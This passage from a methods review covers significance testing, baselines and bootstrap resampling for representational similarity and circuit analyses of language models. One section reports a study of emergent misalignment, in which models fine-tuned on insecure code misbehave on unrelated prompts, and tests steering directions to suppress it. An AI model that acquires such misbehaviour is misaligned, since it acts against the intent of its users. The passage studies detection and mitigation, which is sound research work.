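| Cat and dog | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Both pairs | 1 | 1 |

The correct matching has the lowest score of the four, so p = 4/4 = 1. The two models agree only that animals differ from vehicles. The right shuffle depends on the claim being tested, and shuffling items is only one of several ways to define the null hypothesis.

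### The calibrated score

A p-value doesn't measure how similar two models are. Gröger and colleagues therefore use the shuffled scores a second time, to rescale the original one. Put the original score and the K shuffled scores in ascending order, and let τ be the score in position ⌈(1 − α)(K + 1)⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 999 shuffles and α = 0.05, this is the 950th of 1,000. If s is the original score and s_max the highest possible score, usually 1, the *calibrated score* is

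s_cal = max((s − τ)/(s_max − τ), 0).

The calibrated score is zero when the original score does not exceed the threshold and one when the similarity is perfect. A positive calibrated score implies p ≤ α.

In the earlier case of 100 items and a width of 4,096, a true CKA of 0.25 produced a measured value of 0.982, which looked like near-identity. If τ from the shuffled scores is 0.977, the calibrated score is (0.982 − 0.977)/(1 − 0.977) = 0.22, close to the true value. For the four words, the observed CKA of 0.84 is below the τ of 0.98, so the calibrated score is zero.

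The calibrated score changes with the number of items even when the similarity stays the same, which is a problem for small studies. Suppose two models have an RSA of 0.30 and no prompt stands out. With 10 prompts, τ is about 0.28 and the calibrated score is 0.03. The calibrated score rises to 0.24 with 30 prompts and 0.28 with 100. Calibrated scores from studies of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable, and a score of zero from 10 prompts may only mean that there were too few prompts. The score also changes with α, so Gröger and colleagues advise reporting the p-value with it.

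Shuffling also can't show that one pair of models is more alike than another. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* points out that the null hypothesis for that comparison is that the two similarities are equal, whereas shuffling simulates the case where there is no similarity. Two pairs with almost the same score can have p-values of 0.04 and 0.06.

### How often the test is right

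*Statistical inference on representational geometries* defines a test as valid when its false-positive rate does not exceed the chosen level. Gröger and colleagues checked this on their simulated unrelated representations, using 200 shuffles and a 5% level, and the false-positive rate never exceeded 5%. When they added a shared signal, the detection rate rose quickly as the signal got stronger.

*A Family of Divergence Measures for Evaluating the Reconstruction Quality* (2026) evaluates the Mantel test on simulated pairs of tables for items in five groups, with 200 simulations per setting and a shared signal of varying strength. With 50 items, the test gave false positives 4% of the time when there was no signal. It detected a signal of 0.1 only 3% of the time, no better than chance, and a signal of 0.3 in 62.5% of cases. Power reached at least 95% at a signal of 0.4, or at 0.3 with 100 or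 more items. The signal scale is specific to this simulation and is not an RSA value. Still, a test with 50 items can be valid and miss a moderate effect more than a third of the time.

Power is lower still when the hypothesis concerns one property among many. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, simulated noisy similarity tables that combined several properties, such as whether an object is alive. They tested for each property separately, using a Mantel test with 1,000 shuffles, and repeated this 1,000 times. In one set of simulations, each table covered 50 objects and five properties. The test had low power for properties that contributed little variance, because the other properties masked them. When they first split the table into separate dimensions and tested those, they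 could detect the properties at higher noise levels. So a non-significant Mantel test between a model's RDM and a table of grammatical gender, for example, is poor evidence that the model doesn't represent gender.

### When a trivial similarity is significant

Large studies have the opposite problem. With enough items, even a negligible similarity becomes significant. The variance formula gives the approximate RSA needed for a one-sided p-value of 0.05:

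| Prompts | No prompt stands out | Half the variance from prompts that stand out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| 30 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

An RSA of 0.04 from 1,000 prompts would be significant in either column, while an RSA of 0.25 from ten prompts would not be significant in either, even though it could reflect a much stronger similarity. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* reports a similar case in simulated brain data from 12 people, where several candidate models had very small correlations with the brain RDM, yet all but one were significant. That test compared results across people instead of shuffling items, so the problem isn't limited to permutation tests.

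The null hypothesis that two language models' representations are completely unrelated is hardly ever true, because both models have learned from similar text and both may represent long prompts differently from short ones. We therefore learn almost nothing new by rejecting it with 10,000 prompts.

This is a good reason not to report a p-value alone, but the test is still useful. In a study of 30 prompts, a reader can't tell without it whether a score exceeds chance. The solution is to report the size of the effect beside the p-value. For example, a study of 100 prompts might report a CKA of 0.60, an average of 0.20 for shuffled prompts, a threshold of 0.22, a calibrated score of 0.49 and p = 0.001 from 999 shuffles. If the CKA had been 0.24, the p-value might have been the same, but the calibrated score would have been 0.03.

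Whether a calibrated score is large enough to matter is a separate question. Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that representational similarity has no ground-truth scale, so a score of 0.49 does not mean that two models share half of anything. The score can be interpreted only by comparing it with others obtained in the same way, on the same number of items.

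## What should a result be compared with?

A score higher than the shuffled scores shows only that the models have something in common, which may be trivial. Suppose two models both respond to the length of a text, so that each model's RDM has a correlation of 0.5 with a table of differences in length, but the RDMs are otherwise unrelated. Their RSA will be about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With 30 prompts, that exceeds both significance thresholds given above (0.08 and 0.16), whatever concept the researcher meant to study. Shared words or topics can have the same effect.

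Researchers can easily conclude too much from such a test. *Dead Weights, Live Signals* (2026) ran 50 simple factual questions through a Llama model and a Qwen model, and fitted a linear map from one set of representations to the other. The map had an R² (the share of the variance it accounts for) of 0.299. With the questions shuffled in the Qwen model, R² was −0.243, which is worse than always predicting the average. The paper concluded that the models share "genuine cross-architecture semantic geometry". But the map might have done as well if both models had responded only to the wording of the questions, because shuffling destroys that connection too.

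*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* calls a null hypothesis of this kind a strawman, because it leaves out known features that could explain the result. A benchmark model includes those features and is random in every other respect. New ideas almost always win against a strawman, and the article estimates that this problem has affected more than three thousand studies of brain networks in a decade. Researchers who study language models can choose from several stronger comparisons:

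| Comparison | What it keeps | What a result that beats it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled items or labels | Each model's own geometry | No relation at all |
| Untrained network of the same architecture | The input text and the architecture | An effect of the text and architecture alone |
| Static word vectors | The company each word usually keeps | An effect of simple word associations |
| Regression on input similarity | Whatever the chosen input features cannot predict | Agreement due to those features |
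| Random directions of equal size | The strength of an intervention | An effect that any push of that size would have |

### Untrained networks and the dead salmon

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it 15 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest at 8,064 points, and 16 points in the salmon came out as significantly active. None remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

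*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025, since revised) argues that interpretability research has a similar problem. Its equivalent of the salmon is a network with random weights, which cannot have learned anything. The paper collects evidence that many standard methods, including those that highlight important inputs and those that search for the circuit behind a behaviour, still produce plausible explanations of such networks.

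One example concerns sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers often ask a language model to describe each feature, then score how well the description predicts where the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared these scores for Pythia, a family of open language models, and for copies with random weights. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped. Only a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred scored near chance. Features in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, while most features in the randomised models stayed tied to one or a few tokens, a difference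 the usual scores did not measure.

Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison into a significance test. They compute a result for the trained network and for B copies with random weights, and count the copies that do at least as well. The p-value then comes from the same formula as for shuffled items. They used B = 100 to test probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions that read a property from a model's activations:

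- *Sentiment:* on 1,000 sentences from film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT beat guessing by a wide margin. No layer was significantly better than the random copies.
- *Parts of speech:* only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies, and by much less than they beat the baseline of always choosing the commonest label.
- *Locations of places:* here the copies of a small Pythia model kept their trained embeddings, the vectors with which tokens enter the network, and only the later layers were random. The embeddings alone predicted coordinates with an R² of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly and ended up clearly ahead.

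### Explanations as estimates

A standard correction removes the salmon's apparent brain activity, but it would not remove the sentiment result, which is large and repeatable. It would be a mistake to take the probe's success there as evidence that BERT had learned about sentiment. Méloux and colleagues therefore propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which explanations they allow, and how they measure the errors. They would then report the remaining error, the uncertainty, and how the result compares with explicit alternatives.

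An explanation can fail in four ways. The estimate may be noisy, or even the best of the allowed explanations may fit badly. Several incompatible explanations may fit equally well. Or the researcher may have measured something other than what the claim is about, which is the main danger with similarity scores. For example, a CKA of 0.6 on prompts about honesty measures how similarly two models represent those prompts. That similarity may come from the prompts' topics or length, even if the models represent honesty differently.

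A better null hypothesis does not help when several explanations fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues give the example of a network in which two units, A and B, both copy a binary input X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. "The network uses only A", "it uses only B" and "it uses both" all predict the output perfectly, so all three would beat a random network by the same margin. Intervening on the units can separate them. If we set B to 1 while X is 0, the output becomes 1, which rules out the first explanation. Doing the same with A rules out the second.

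### What the words already contain

An untrained network shows what part of a result remains without any learning. A harder test is to compare the language model with static word vectors, such as GloVe and Word2Vec, which have learned only simple facts about words. They give each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. Averaging the vectors of a sentence's words gives a vector for the sentence but discards word order.

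Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used word vectors to repeat several well-known analyses of language models. Earlier researchers had read the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures from the activations of Llama-2, and took this as evidence of an internal model of the world. On about 7,000 test items of each kind, word vectors predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 reached 0.87 and 0.78. Part of its advantage came from information about which place or person a name refers to. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which include that information, reached 0.79 for places and 0.80 for years of death, against about 0.89 and 0.82 for Llama-2 on the same items.

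According to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), how often two place names occur together depends mainly on how far apart the places are, and the same is true of words for times. The paper proves that a word-embedding model trained on such text will arrange the places like a map. Two language models could therefore represent geography in very similar ways because both have learned which names occur together.

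A weak baseline for word associations can mislead. In another of the analyses that Barenholtz repeated, 25 language models separated sentences about pain from matched controls with an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen pain sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen control.) Independent reviewers found that keyword counts reached at most 0.73, and concluded that the separation was not lexical. Averaged word vectors reached 0.85 to 0.88, about halfway between the keyword counts and the language models.

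The language models still did better on several tests. Llama-2's median error in locating places was about 760 km, compared with 2,450 km for the Wikipedia vectors, and the language models were much better at telling pain from intense positive experiences. Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models lack a model of the world, but beating static vectors doesn't prove that they have one, since a language model could have learned richer word associations than a static vector can hold.

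### Removing similarity that is already in the inputs

Instead of comparing a score with a simpler one, a researcher can subtract what the inputs explain. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, do this with a regression. Let K be the table of similarities between items in one model and K⁰ the same table computed from the raw inputs. The corrected table is

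K − aK⁰, where a = Σᵢⱼ K⁰ᵢⱼKᵢⱼ / Σᵢⱼ (K⁰ᵢⱼ)².

This choice of a makes the remaining entries as small as possible. The researcher corrects the second model's table in the same way, then computes the usual score from the two corrected tables. (For CKA, the method also removes negative eigenvalues, which a valid table of inner products can't have.)

The four words from the earlier example show how much this can change the result. Suppose we already know which words are animals and which are vehicles, and let the input table contain 0 for a pair of the same kind and 1 for a mixed pair. If we regress each model's ranked distances on this table, with an intercept, and correlate the residuals, RSA falls from 0.43 to −0.82. The models agree about the two groups but disagree about nearly everything else, as the shuffles within groups also indicated.

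Cui and colleagues first applied the correction to image networks. They made two copies of a network trained on photographs and added so much noise to the weights that the copies were effectively random. On 20 images, the first layers of the two random copies had a CKA of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for the original network and a version trained further on similar images. After the correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72.

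They also fine-tuned a multilingual language model separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, expecting the model to change more when the language was less like English. Ordinary CKA correlated weakly in the wrong direction (−0.36) with a separate measure of how alike the languages are, while corrected CKA correlated strongly in the expected direction (0.92). This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because it covers only four languages.

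The correction assumes that input similarity adds linearly to a model's similarities, which is most plausible in early layers. In the last blocks of the image networks, the correction no longer helped to tell related networks from random ones. With text, the researcher also has to choose how to measure input similarity. Length, shared words and averaged word vectors are all reasonable measures, but they would remove different things. If the concept under study is related to the chosen measure, the regression will also remove part of the concept. Shuffling the items is not a reliable way to test what remains, because the variant of the Mantel test that controls for a third table gave many false positives in Guillot and Rousset's simulations.

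### Random directions of equal size

To test whether two models share a representation, some researchers find a direction in one model's activation space that is associated with a behaviour, map it into the second model's space, and check whether adding or subtracting it changes the second model's behaviour. If it does, they still have to show that the effect depends on that particular direction, because any sufficiently large change to the activations might have had the same effect.

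Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, ran this check on four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. A model trained on insecure code may start to misbehave on unrelated requests, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Syed trained each model on insecure code and counted how many of its answers to 115 prompts contained unrequested code. The misalignment direction was the average activation of the retrained model minus that of the original. Syed then used a linear map to transfer the direction from each model to each of the others.

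Subtracting the mapped direction worked in six of the twelve transfers, removing 13 to 46 unwanted code answers. But in all six, subtracting a random direction of the same length removed at least half as many. When Syed instead subtracted a model's own direction, it removed 21 to 51 such answers, and in three of the four models no control removed nearly as many. So each model's own direction seems to matter, while a mapped direction may work mainly by disturbing the model.

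Syed describes the random directions as performing comparably, but they only had to reach half of the effect to count as comparable. The smallest transfer effect, 13 answers in Llama, is hardly larger than the difference of 11 between two runs of the same retrained Llama model without any intervention (72 and 83). One random direction is also a very weak null. By the formula for permutation tests, beating one random direction gives p = 1/2, and reaching p = 0.05 requires beating 19 random directions. In the fourth model, Gemma, the model's own direction failed against one random direction and passed against three others.

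This failure does not occur with every mapped direction. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) transferred a direction that makes models refuse requests. Adding random directions instead produced at most 1% of the effect.

### How the choice of null decides the findings

Kendiukhov (2026), in *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, shows how much can depend on the comparison. The study concerns scGPT and Geneformer, which are built like language models but trained on the activity of genes in single cells. The items are genes. An AI system proposed and tested 141 hypotheses about how the models arrange them, using several null hypotheses:

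1. Shuffle each feature across genes, which destroys the whole geometry.
2. Shuffle the labels that say which gene regulates which.
3. Rewire the network of nearest neighbours at random, but let every gene keep its number of neighbours.
4. Shuffle regulation labels only among pairs of genes that are about equally often active together.
5. Require the result to beat the highest 95th percentile from any of the nulls.

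About 27 findings passed the main null chosen for them, and fewer than 15 passed the strictest requirement. One finding was that genes lie along loops in the models' representation space. The loops were significant against shuffled features in 11 of 12 layers for one set of lung cells, and in all 12 for a second set of lung cells and for immune cells. They were not significant in any of the 24 tests against rewired neighbours. Another finding was that a distance measured along paths between neighbouring genes identifies regulation better than straight-line distance. Its advantage in AUC fell from 0.017 to 0.008 after controlling for genes that are active together, and was no longer significant in two of the three sets of cells.

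The choice of null also determines what a negative result means. The loops were about as strong in networks with randomly chosen neighbours. This fits better with the loops not depending on exactly which genes are neighbours than with Kendiukhov's conclusion that they do. The number of neighbours each gene has may be enough to produce them.

Kendiukhov regards agreement between the two models as the strongest evidence that the structure is biological. Distances between genes had a correlation of 0.75 across the models. But both models learned from gene activity, so genes that are active together could end up close together in both even if neither model represents regulation. Place names that occur together in text raise the same problem. The strictest requirement isn't necessarily the best one, though, because a result can fail it on a null that is irrelevant to the claim.

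### When an untrained network is the wrong comparison

The comparison with the salmon is imperfect because an untrained language model does receive the text, whereas no information about the photographs reached a working brain. The model gives "awful" and "wonderful" different random vectors, and its random layers mix these vectors without erasing the difference. A probe can learn which vectors go with bad reviews. The sentiment information in a random BERT is therefore real, although training did not put it there. Heap and colleagues raise the same possibility about sparse autoencoders, which may correctly describe the simple structure that a random network passes on.

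Méloux and colleagues accept that a layer which fails to beat the random copies may still contain information about parts of speech. They want to measure how much the trained model adds. The right comparison therefore depends on the claim. A comparison with guessing is enough to support the claim that sentiment can be read from a layer, but the claim that the model has learned to represent sentiment requires a comparison with the untrained network.

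For similarity scores, a comparison with random networks can be too strict. The two random image networks had a CKA of 0.99 because both passed on the structure of the images almost unchanged. Even two identical trained networks would have scored only slightly higher. And if two trained models both arrange their inputs much as the raw inputs are arranged, they do represent them alike, so it would be wrong to report that they are dissimilar. The researcher should instead say that the similarity doesn't come from training.

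"An untrained network" can also mean several things, and the choice can reverse a result. Cui and colleagues compared 50 pairs of related image networks with two kinds of random network. In the third block of layers, none of the pairs were more alike under ordinary CKA than networks randomised with noise, but all 50 were more alike than networks whose trained weights had been shuffled. Heap and colleagues found that the trained model was more similar to networks whose weights were redrawn to match the trained ones in size than to networks with their original starting weights. If the random network keeps the trained embeddings, the comparison measures what the later layers add rather than what training adds.

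The comparison with an untrained network is sometimes irrelevant. A company that wants a probe to flag harmful requests mainly needs it to work on new requests. If a probe on an untrained network did equally well, the company would learn that a cheaper method exists, but the original probe would work as well as before. Méloux and colleagues reply that tests of usefulness also need a baseline and a measure of uncertainty. They are right, but a keyword filter may be a better baseline there than an untrained network. They also exempt exploratory work, which aims to find hypotheses worth testing.

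These comparisons take little compute for a small study that claims two models have learned to represent a concept alike. Random copies need no training, and 20 of them are enough for a p-value just below 0.05. With 30 prompts, that means 600 short runs for each model. Static word vectors for the same prompts take seconds to compute, and their RDM can serve as the input table in the regression.

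## How much does a result depend on the prompts that were chosen?

Suppose 30 prompts give an RSA of 0.30 between two models, and none of 999 shuffled scores is as high, so p = 0.001. The models almost certainly have something in common on these prompts. But a researcher who had written 30 other prompts of the same kind might have found 0.15 or 0.45. The *bootstrap* estimates how far the score would move. For prompts, it works as follows:

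1. Draw 30 prompts at random from the original 30, putting each one back after drawing it. Some prompts will come up two or three times, and others not at all.
2. Take the representations of the drawn prompts from both models and compute the score.
3. Repeat the first two steps at least 1,000 times.
4. Use the standard deviation of these scores as the standard error of the original score.

If the standard deviation is 0.08, a 95% confidence interval is 0.30 ± 2.05 × 0.08, or 0.14 to 0.46. The multiplier 2.05 comes from the t-distribution with 29 degrees of freedom. Many researchers instead report the range that contains the middle 95% of the resampled scores. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* recommends the t-based interval over this range for small samples, because the range doesn't account for uncertainty about the standard deviation.

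A permutation test shuffles how prompts are matched between models, so its scores scatter around the chance level. The bootstrap resamples the prompts but leaves the matching intact, so its scores should scatter around the observed one. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla, 2026) used both methods on the same result. The study mapped brain scans of eight people into a common space, and tested whether one person's response to a picture could pick out another person's response to the same picture from 515 candidates. It did so 82.2% of the time, with a bootstrap interval of 80.8% to 83.5%. When the pictures were shuffled, the average was 0.2%, and none of 10,000 shuffles came close to the real result. The permutation test rules out luck, and the bootstrap shows that a different sample of pictures would have changed the figure by only a point or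 two.

The bootstrap treats the sample as representative of the population, so the interval applies only to prompts like those in the sample. With only thirty factual questions in English, a researcher can't estimate how the score would change with computer code or questions in Thai. If the prompts come in groups, such as three paraphrases of each of ten facts, the researcher should resample whole facts, keeping each fact's paraphrases together, for the same reason that a permutation test should shuffle whole groups.

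### Why repeated prompts raise the score

The simple version of the bootstrap gives misleading results for similarity scores because it can draw the same prompt twice. The distance between the two copies is zero in both models, so the models match perfectly on that pair regardless of what they represent.

For example, suppose a resample of the four words from the earlier example contains "cat" twice, "dog" once and "car" once. Its six distances are 0, 4, 4, 7, 7 and 9 in model A, and 0, 4, 4, 10, 10 and 8 in model B. Their rank correlation is 0.82. Without the zero distance between the two copies of "cat", it is 0.67.

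Any two draws from n items have a 1/n chance of being the same item, so on average a share q = 1/n of the pairs consists of copies. These pairs all have the lowest rank in both models. If the other pairs have a rank correlation of r, the RSA of the whole resample is about

[3q + r(1 − q)²] / (1 + q + q²).

| Items | Average resampled RSA, unrelated models | Average resampled RSA, r = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
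| 10 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.30 |

With 30 prompts, two unrelated models score 0.10 on average, above the 0.08 needed for significance when no prompt stands out. With ten prompts, the resampled scores centre far above the score the researcher observed.

Other scores have the same problem. In a resample of 30 items, about 63% have a copy, and that copy is the item's nearest neighbour in both models. Unrelated models could therefore score above 0.6 on mKNN with k = 1, instead of 0.03, if the software breaks ties between copies the same way for both. Copies also undo the correction in debiased CKA, which removes the large values on the diagonal, because the same values appear off the diagonal wherever an item is compared with its copy. With 100 items and an effective dimension of 20, debiased CKA between unrelated models would average about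 0.2 instead of zero.

### Dropping copies or drawing fewer items

The simplest way to handle repeated prompts in RSA is to leave out every pair of copies of the same prompt before computing the correlation, as *Statistical inference on representational geometries* does. If a resample contains "cat" twice, this drops the distance between the two copies but keeps each copy's distances to "dog" and "car".

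Social scientists met the problem earlier, when they resampled the members of a network and had to decide how a person relates to their own copy. *Snowboot* (Chen, Gel and colleagues, 2018) traces this procedure, the vertex bootstrap, to work by Snijders and Borgatti in 1999. The original version assigns the two copies a relation drawn at random from the whole network. *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023) studies systems that decide whether two samples come from the same person. It finds that the vertex bootstrap overestimates the variance in small samples, so the resulting intervals can be wider than necessary.

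Another way is to draw fewer items without replacement, so that no item appears twice. *Invariant recognition drives neural representations of action sequences* (2016) compared models with brain recordings of people watching 50 videos, and drew 30 of the videos in each of 50 rounds. The spread of scores across such draws generally needs rescaling before it can serve as a standard error. If the score behaves roughly like an average over items, drawing m of n items gives a variance of (n − m)/m times the correct one. For 30 of 50 that is 0.67, so the standard deviation is 18% too small. For half of the items the factor is exactly 1, so no rescaling is needed. *CLARITY* (2020), a method for comparing tables of similarities, also uses halves, on the grounds that the bootstrap is not straightforwardly valid for such tables. But it splits the features that describe the items, so it measures a different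 uncertainty.

Neither remedy suits a score whose chance level depends on the number of items. With k = 10, the chance level of mKNN is 0.34 for 30 prompts and 0.71 for 15, so the representations would look more similar on half-samples than on the full set. Dropping copies causes a milder version of this problem, because a resample of 30 contains only about 19 different prompts. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues avoided it by resampling only the pictures they searched with and keeping the 515 candidates fixed. With mKNN, an analyst could similarly compute each prompt's overlap once, using all the prompts as possible neighbours, and then resample these overlaps. The resulting interval is somewhat too narrow, because it leaves out the variation that comes from having different neighbours.

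Resampling cannot fix very small studies. Four words can produce 256 different resamples, counting the order of the draws. Of these, 88 contain at most two different words, so there is no variation in distance and a correlation cannot be computed.

### Other subjects as well as other items

The interval of 80.8% to 83.5% for the brain scans estimates how much the result would vary if the same eight people saw other pictures. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues also calculated an interval for other people, by leaving out each person in turn and measuring how much the result changed. That interval ran from 73.4% to 90.9%, more than six times as wide. A claim about people in general needs an interval that allows for variation in both the pictures and the people.

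A significance test that ignores variation between stimuli can produce many false positives. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* simulated two models of the brain that predicted brain data equally well over 1,000 images, then gave each simulated experiment a small sample of those images. By chance, one model did better on the sampled images. Tests that allowed only for differences between subjects could count this chance difference as significant, and their false-positive rate rose with the number of subjects, reaching 60% at 40 subjects. Adding subjects made the estimate for the sampled images more precise, but the difference between the models still came from the choice of images.

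The obvious solution is to resample both subjects and items in each round. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) analyses this procedure for any data in rows and columns. In an example from *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018), if a subject is drawn twice and an item three times, that subject's response to that item counts six times.

This multiplication makes the variance too large. In an ordinary bootstrap, the number of times an observation comes up has a mean of 1 and a variance of about 1, which gives the right answer for independent observations. When the count is the product of two such numbers, its variance is about 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. Any variation that belongs to a single combination of subject and item, including measurement noise, therefore enters three times:

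| Method | Variance it estimates |
|---|---|
| Correct value | subjects + items + noise |
| Resampling subjects only | subjects + noise |
| Resampling items only | items + noise |
| Resampling both | subjects + items + 3 × noise |

The corrected variance is twice the sum of the two single-factor bootstrap variances, minus the variance from resampling both factors. If subjects contribute 2, items 4 and noise 1 (in any unit), the three bootstraps give 3, 5 and 9. The corrected variance is then 2 × (3 + 5) − 9 = 7, which is the true total. A version for small samples includes factors such as n/(n − 1). Because the estimates are noisy, the result is kept between the larger single-factor variance and the uncorrected variance from resampling both.

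The variance estimate becomes more inflated as noise makes up a larger share of the variation. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) shows that the estimate is about three times too high when all the variation is noise, and about seven times too high with three factors. According to *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects*, McCullagh proved in 2000 that no resampling method gives the correct variance for this kind of data. The correction doesn't contradict that proof, because it arithmetically combines three resampling results, each of which is wrong in a known way.

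To test it, the researchers simulated brain scans from the layers of an image-recognition network, with 10 to 160 images and 5 to 80 subjects, and ran 100 simulated experiments for each setting. Resampling images gave an accurate standard error with about 40 or more images, but overestimated it with fewer. Resampling subjects gave an accurate standard error with about 20 or more subjects, but underestimated it with fewer. The corrected method was accurate with at least about 40 images and 20 subjects, and a wrong layer significantly beat the right one in only 0.3% of simulations. In recordings from the visual cortex of mice, the method was again accurate with about 40 or more images and slightly conservative with fewer. A study with 30 prompts can therefore use the item bootstrap, but its intervals will probably be somewhat too wide.

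The item bootstrap is cautious partly because it also weights each pair of prompts by the product of their two counts. If two models are unrelated and no prompt stands out, all the variance in RSA comes from individual pairs, and the item bootstrap triples it. A true standard deviation of 0.05 then appears as about 0.09. Similarly, Xiong and colleagues consider the bootstrap unreliable for their distance between representations when the true distance is close to zero, and recommend a permutation test or a special form of resampling instead. An interval that includes zero is therefore weaker evidence against a relation than a high p-value from a permutation test.

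For language models, the second factor is the set of models, and the threshold of about 20 subjects is hard to meet, particularly because models from the same family aren't independent. Repeated runs of a model on the same prompt normally give the same activations, so there is little measurement noise. But a prompt whose representation is unusual in only one model affects the calculation in the same way as noise. Xiong and colleagues also recommend resampling the recorded cells or units together with the inputs, but a researcher who has saved every unit in a layer can skip this step.

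Sometimes a study includes every item its claim covers, so there are no others to generalise to. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* cites a study of finger movements that included all five fingers. The same applies to a comparison of how two models arrange the seven days of the week, as long as the claim is about the days themselves. If each day appears in a sentence, that sentence is still only one of many that could have been used.

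### How stable are circuits?

The largest published test of this kind in language models concerns *circuits*, the small subnetworks that researchers think produce a particular behaviour. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched for circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the version of that Llama model trained to follow instructions. The three tasks were to complete a sentence with the right person's name, to choose the verb form that agrees with a noun, and to name a year later than the one in the prompt.

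Méloux and colleagues studied a method that scores each connection in the network by how much the answer changes when the signal on that connection comes from a corrupted prompt. The method averages these scores over all the prompts and keeps the highest-scoring connections as the circuit. They drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and repeated the whole search on each. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

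| Change to the prompts | Mean overlap of circuits |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.56 |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.79 |
| Paraphrases | 0.80 |

The paraphrase average leaves out the verb task, on which circuits were relatively stable. Méloux and colleagues report both figures for five combinations of model and task, where the overlap averages 0.43 under the bootstrap and 0.80 under paraphrase. They conclude that the general mechanism is more stable under rewording than under a change in the sample.

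That conclusion is doubtful, because a bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing new prompts, and new prompts gave an overlap of 0.79. The runs probably differed in some other way too. On the name task, the circuits in the basic Llama model disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap runs, but on only 15% with newly generated prompts. The low bootstrap overlap is still a reason for caution about circuits found on a single dataset, but the gap between 0.56 and 0.80 does not cleanly separate the effect of sampling from the effect of wording.

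The instability starts with individual prompts, because a connection's measured importance varies from one prompt to the next. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was about half the mean when importance was calculated exactly, and often exceeded the mean with the faster approximation that most researchers use. Because a cutoff then determines which connections are in the circuit, small differences in average importance can change which ones are included.

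In some cases, the search settings mattered even more than the prompts. Méloux and colleagues ran seven variants of the search on the instruction-trained Llama model and compared each resulting circuit with the most typical of the seven. For the year task, one variant's circuit had an overlap of 0.086 with the typical one. The two circuits had 10 and 28 connections and shared three, yet they reproduced the model's answers about equally well. Part of the low overlap comes from the difference in size, since circuits of these sizes cannot overlap by more than 0.36. For the name task, the lowest overlap was 0.071, which is one shared connection out of fourteen.

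Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its mean overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They describe this threshold as tentative and want the field to discuss it. Of the eight combinations of model and task in their bootstrap results, only GPT-2 small on the verb task meets it. The threshold is stricter for some circuits than for others. Two circuits of ten connections need to share nine to pass, because sharing eight gives an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67.

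An unstable circuit isn't necessarily a product of chance. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, so two random circuits of 20 connections would almost never share one. Yet across the 330 circuits that the researchers found for the year task under different settings, only 464 different connections appeared, and one of them was in 92% of the circuits. The circuits may share a stable core that the Jaccard index obscures because it weights every connection equally. The study covers only small models, simple tasks and one family of search methods.

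### From circuits to similarity scores

The 0.56 overlap and the 0.8 threshold can't be applied to CKA or RSA, because the overlap compares repeated analyses of one model, while CKA and RSA compare two models. Both also combine all pairs of items without a cutoff, so their scores should change more smoothly when the prompts change. mKNN is closer to the circuit case, because a slight change in distance can move an item into or out of the k nearest neighbors.

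Duplicate prompts in a bootstrap sample are harmless in the circuit study, because each prompt has its own importance scores and a prompt drawn twice counts twice in the average. Bootstrap code from such a study, applied to RSA or CKA, will inflate the scores without giving an error message.

A researcher still has to repeat the whole analysis on every resample, including any step that uses the prompts to choose a layer or to find dominant directions to remove. Otherwise the interval leaves out how much those choices would vary with different prompts. The paraphrase test also still applies, and it needs no correction for copies. The researcher rewords each of the 30 prompts, runs both models again and recomputes the score. If an RSA of 0.30 falls to 0.10, much of the similarity depended on the original wording, which resampling the original prompts might not have revealed.

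## What happens when only the best layer or the best analysis is reported?

Two models with 32 layers each have 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs of layers, and researchers rarely know in advance which pair should match. Many therefore compute the score for every pair and report the highest. With 1,024 scores to choose from, the highest will look good by chance even if the models share nothing.

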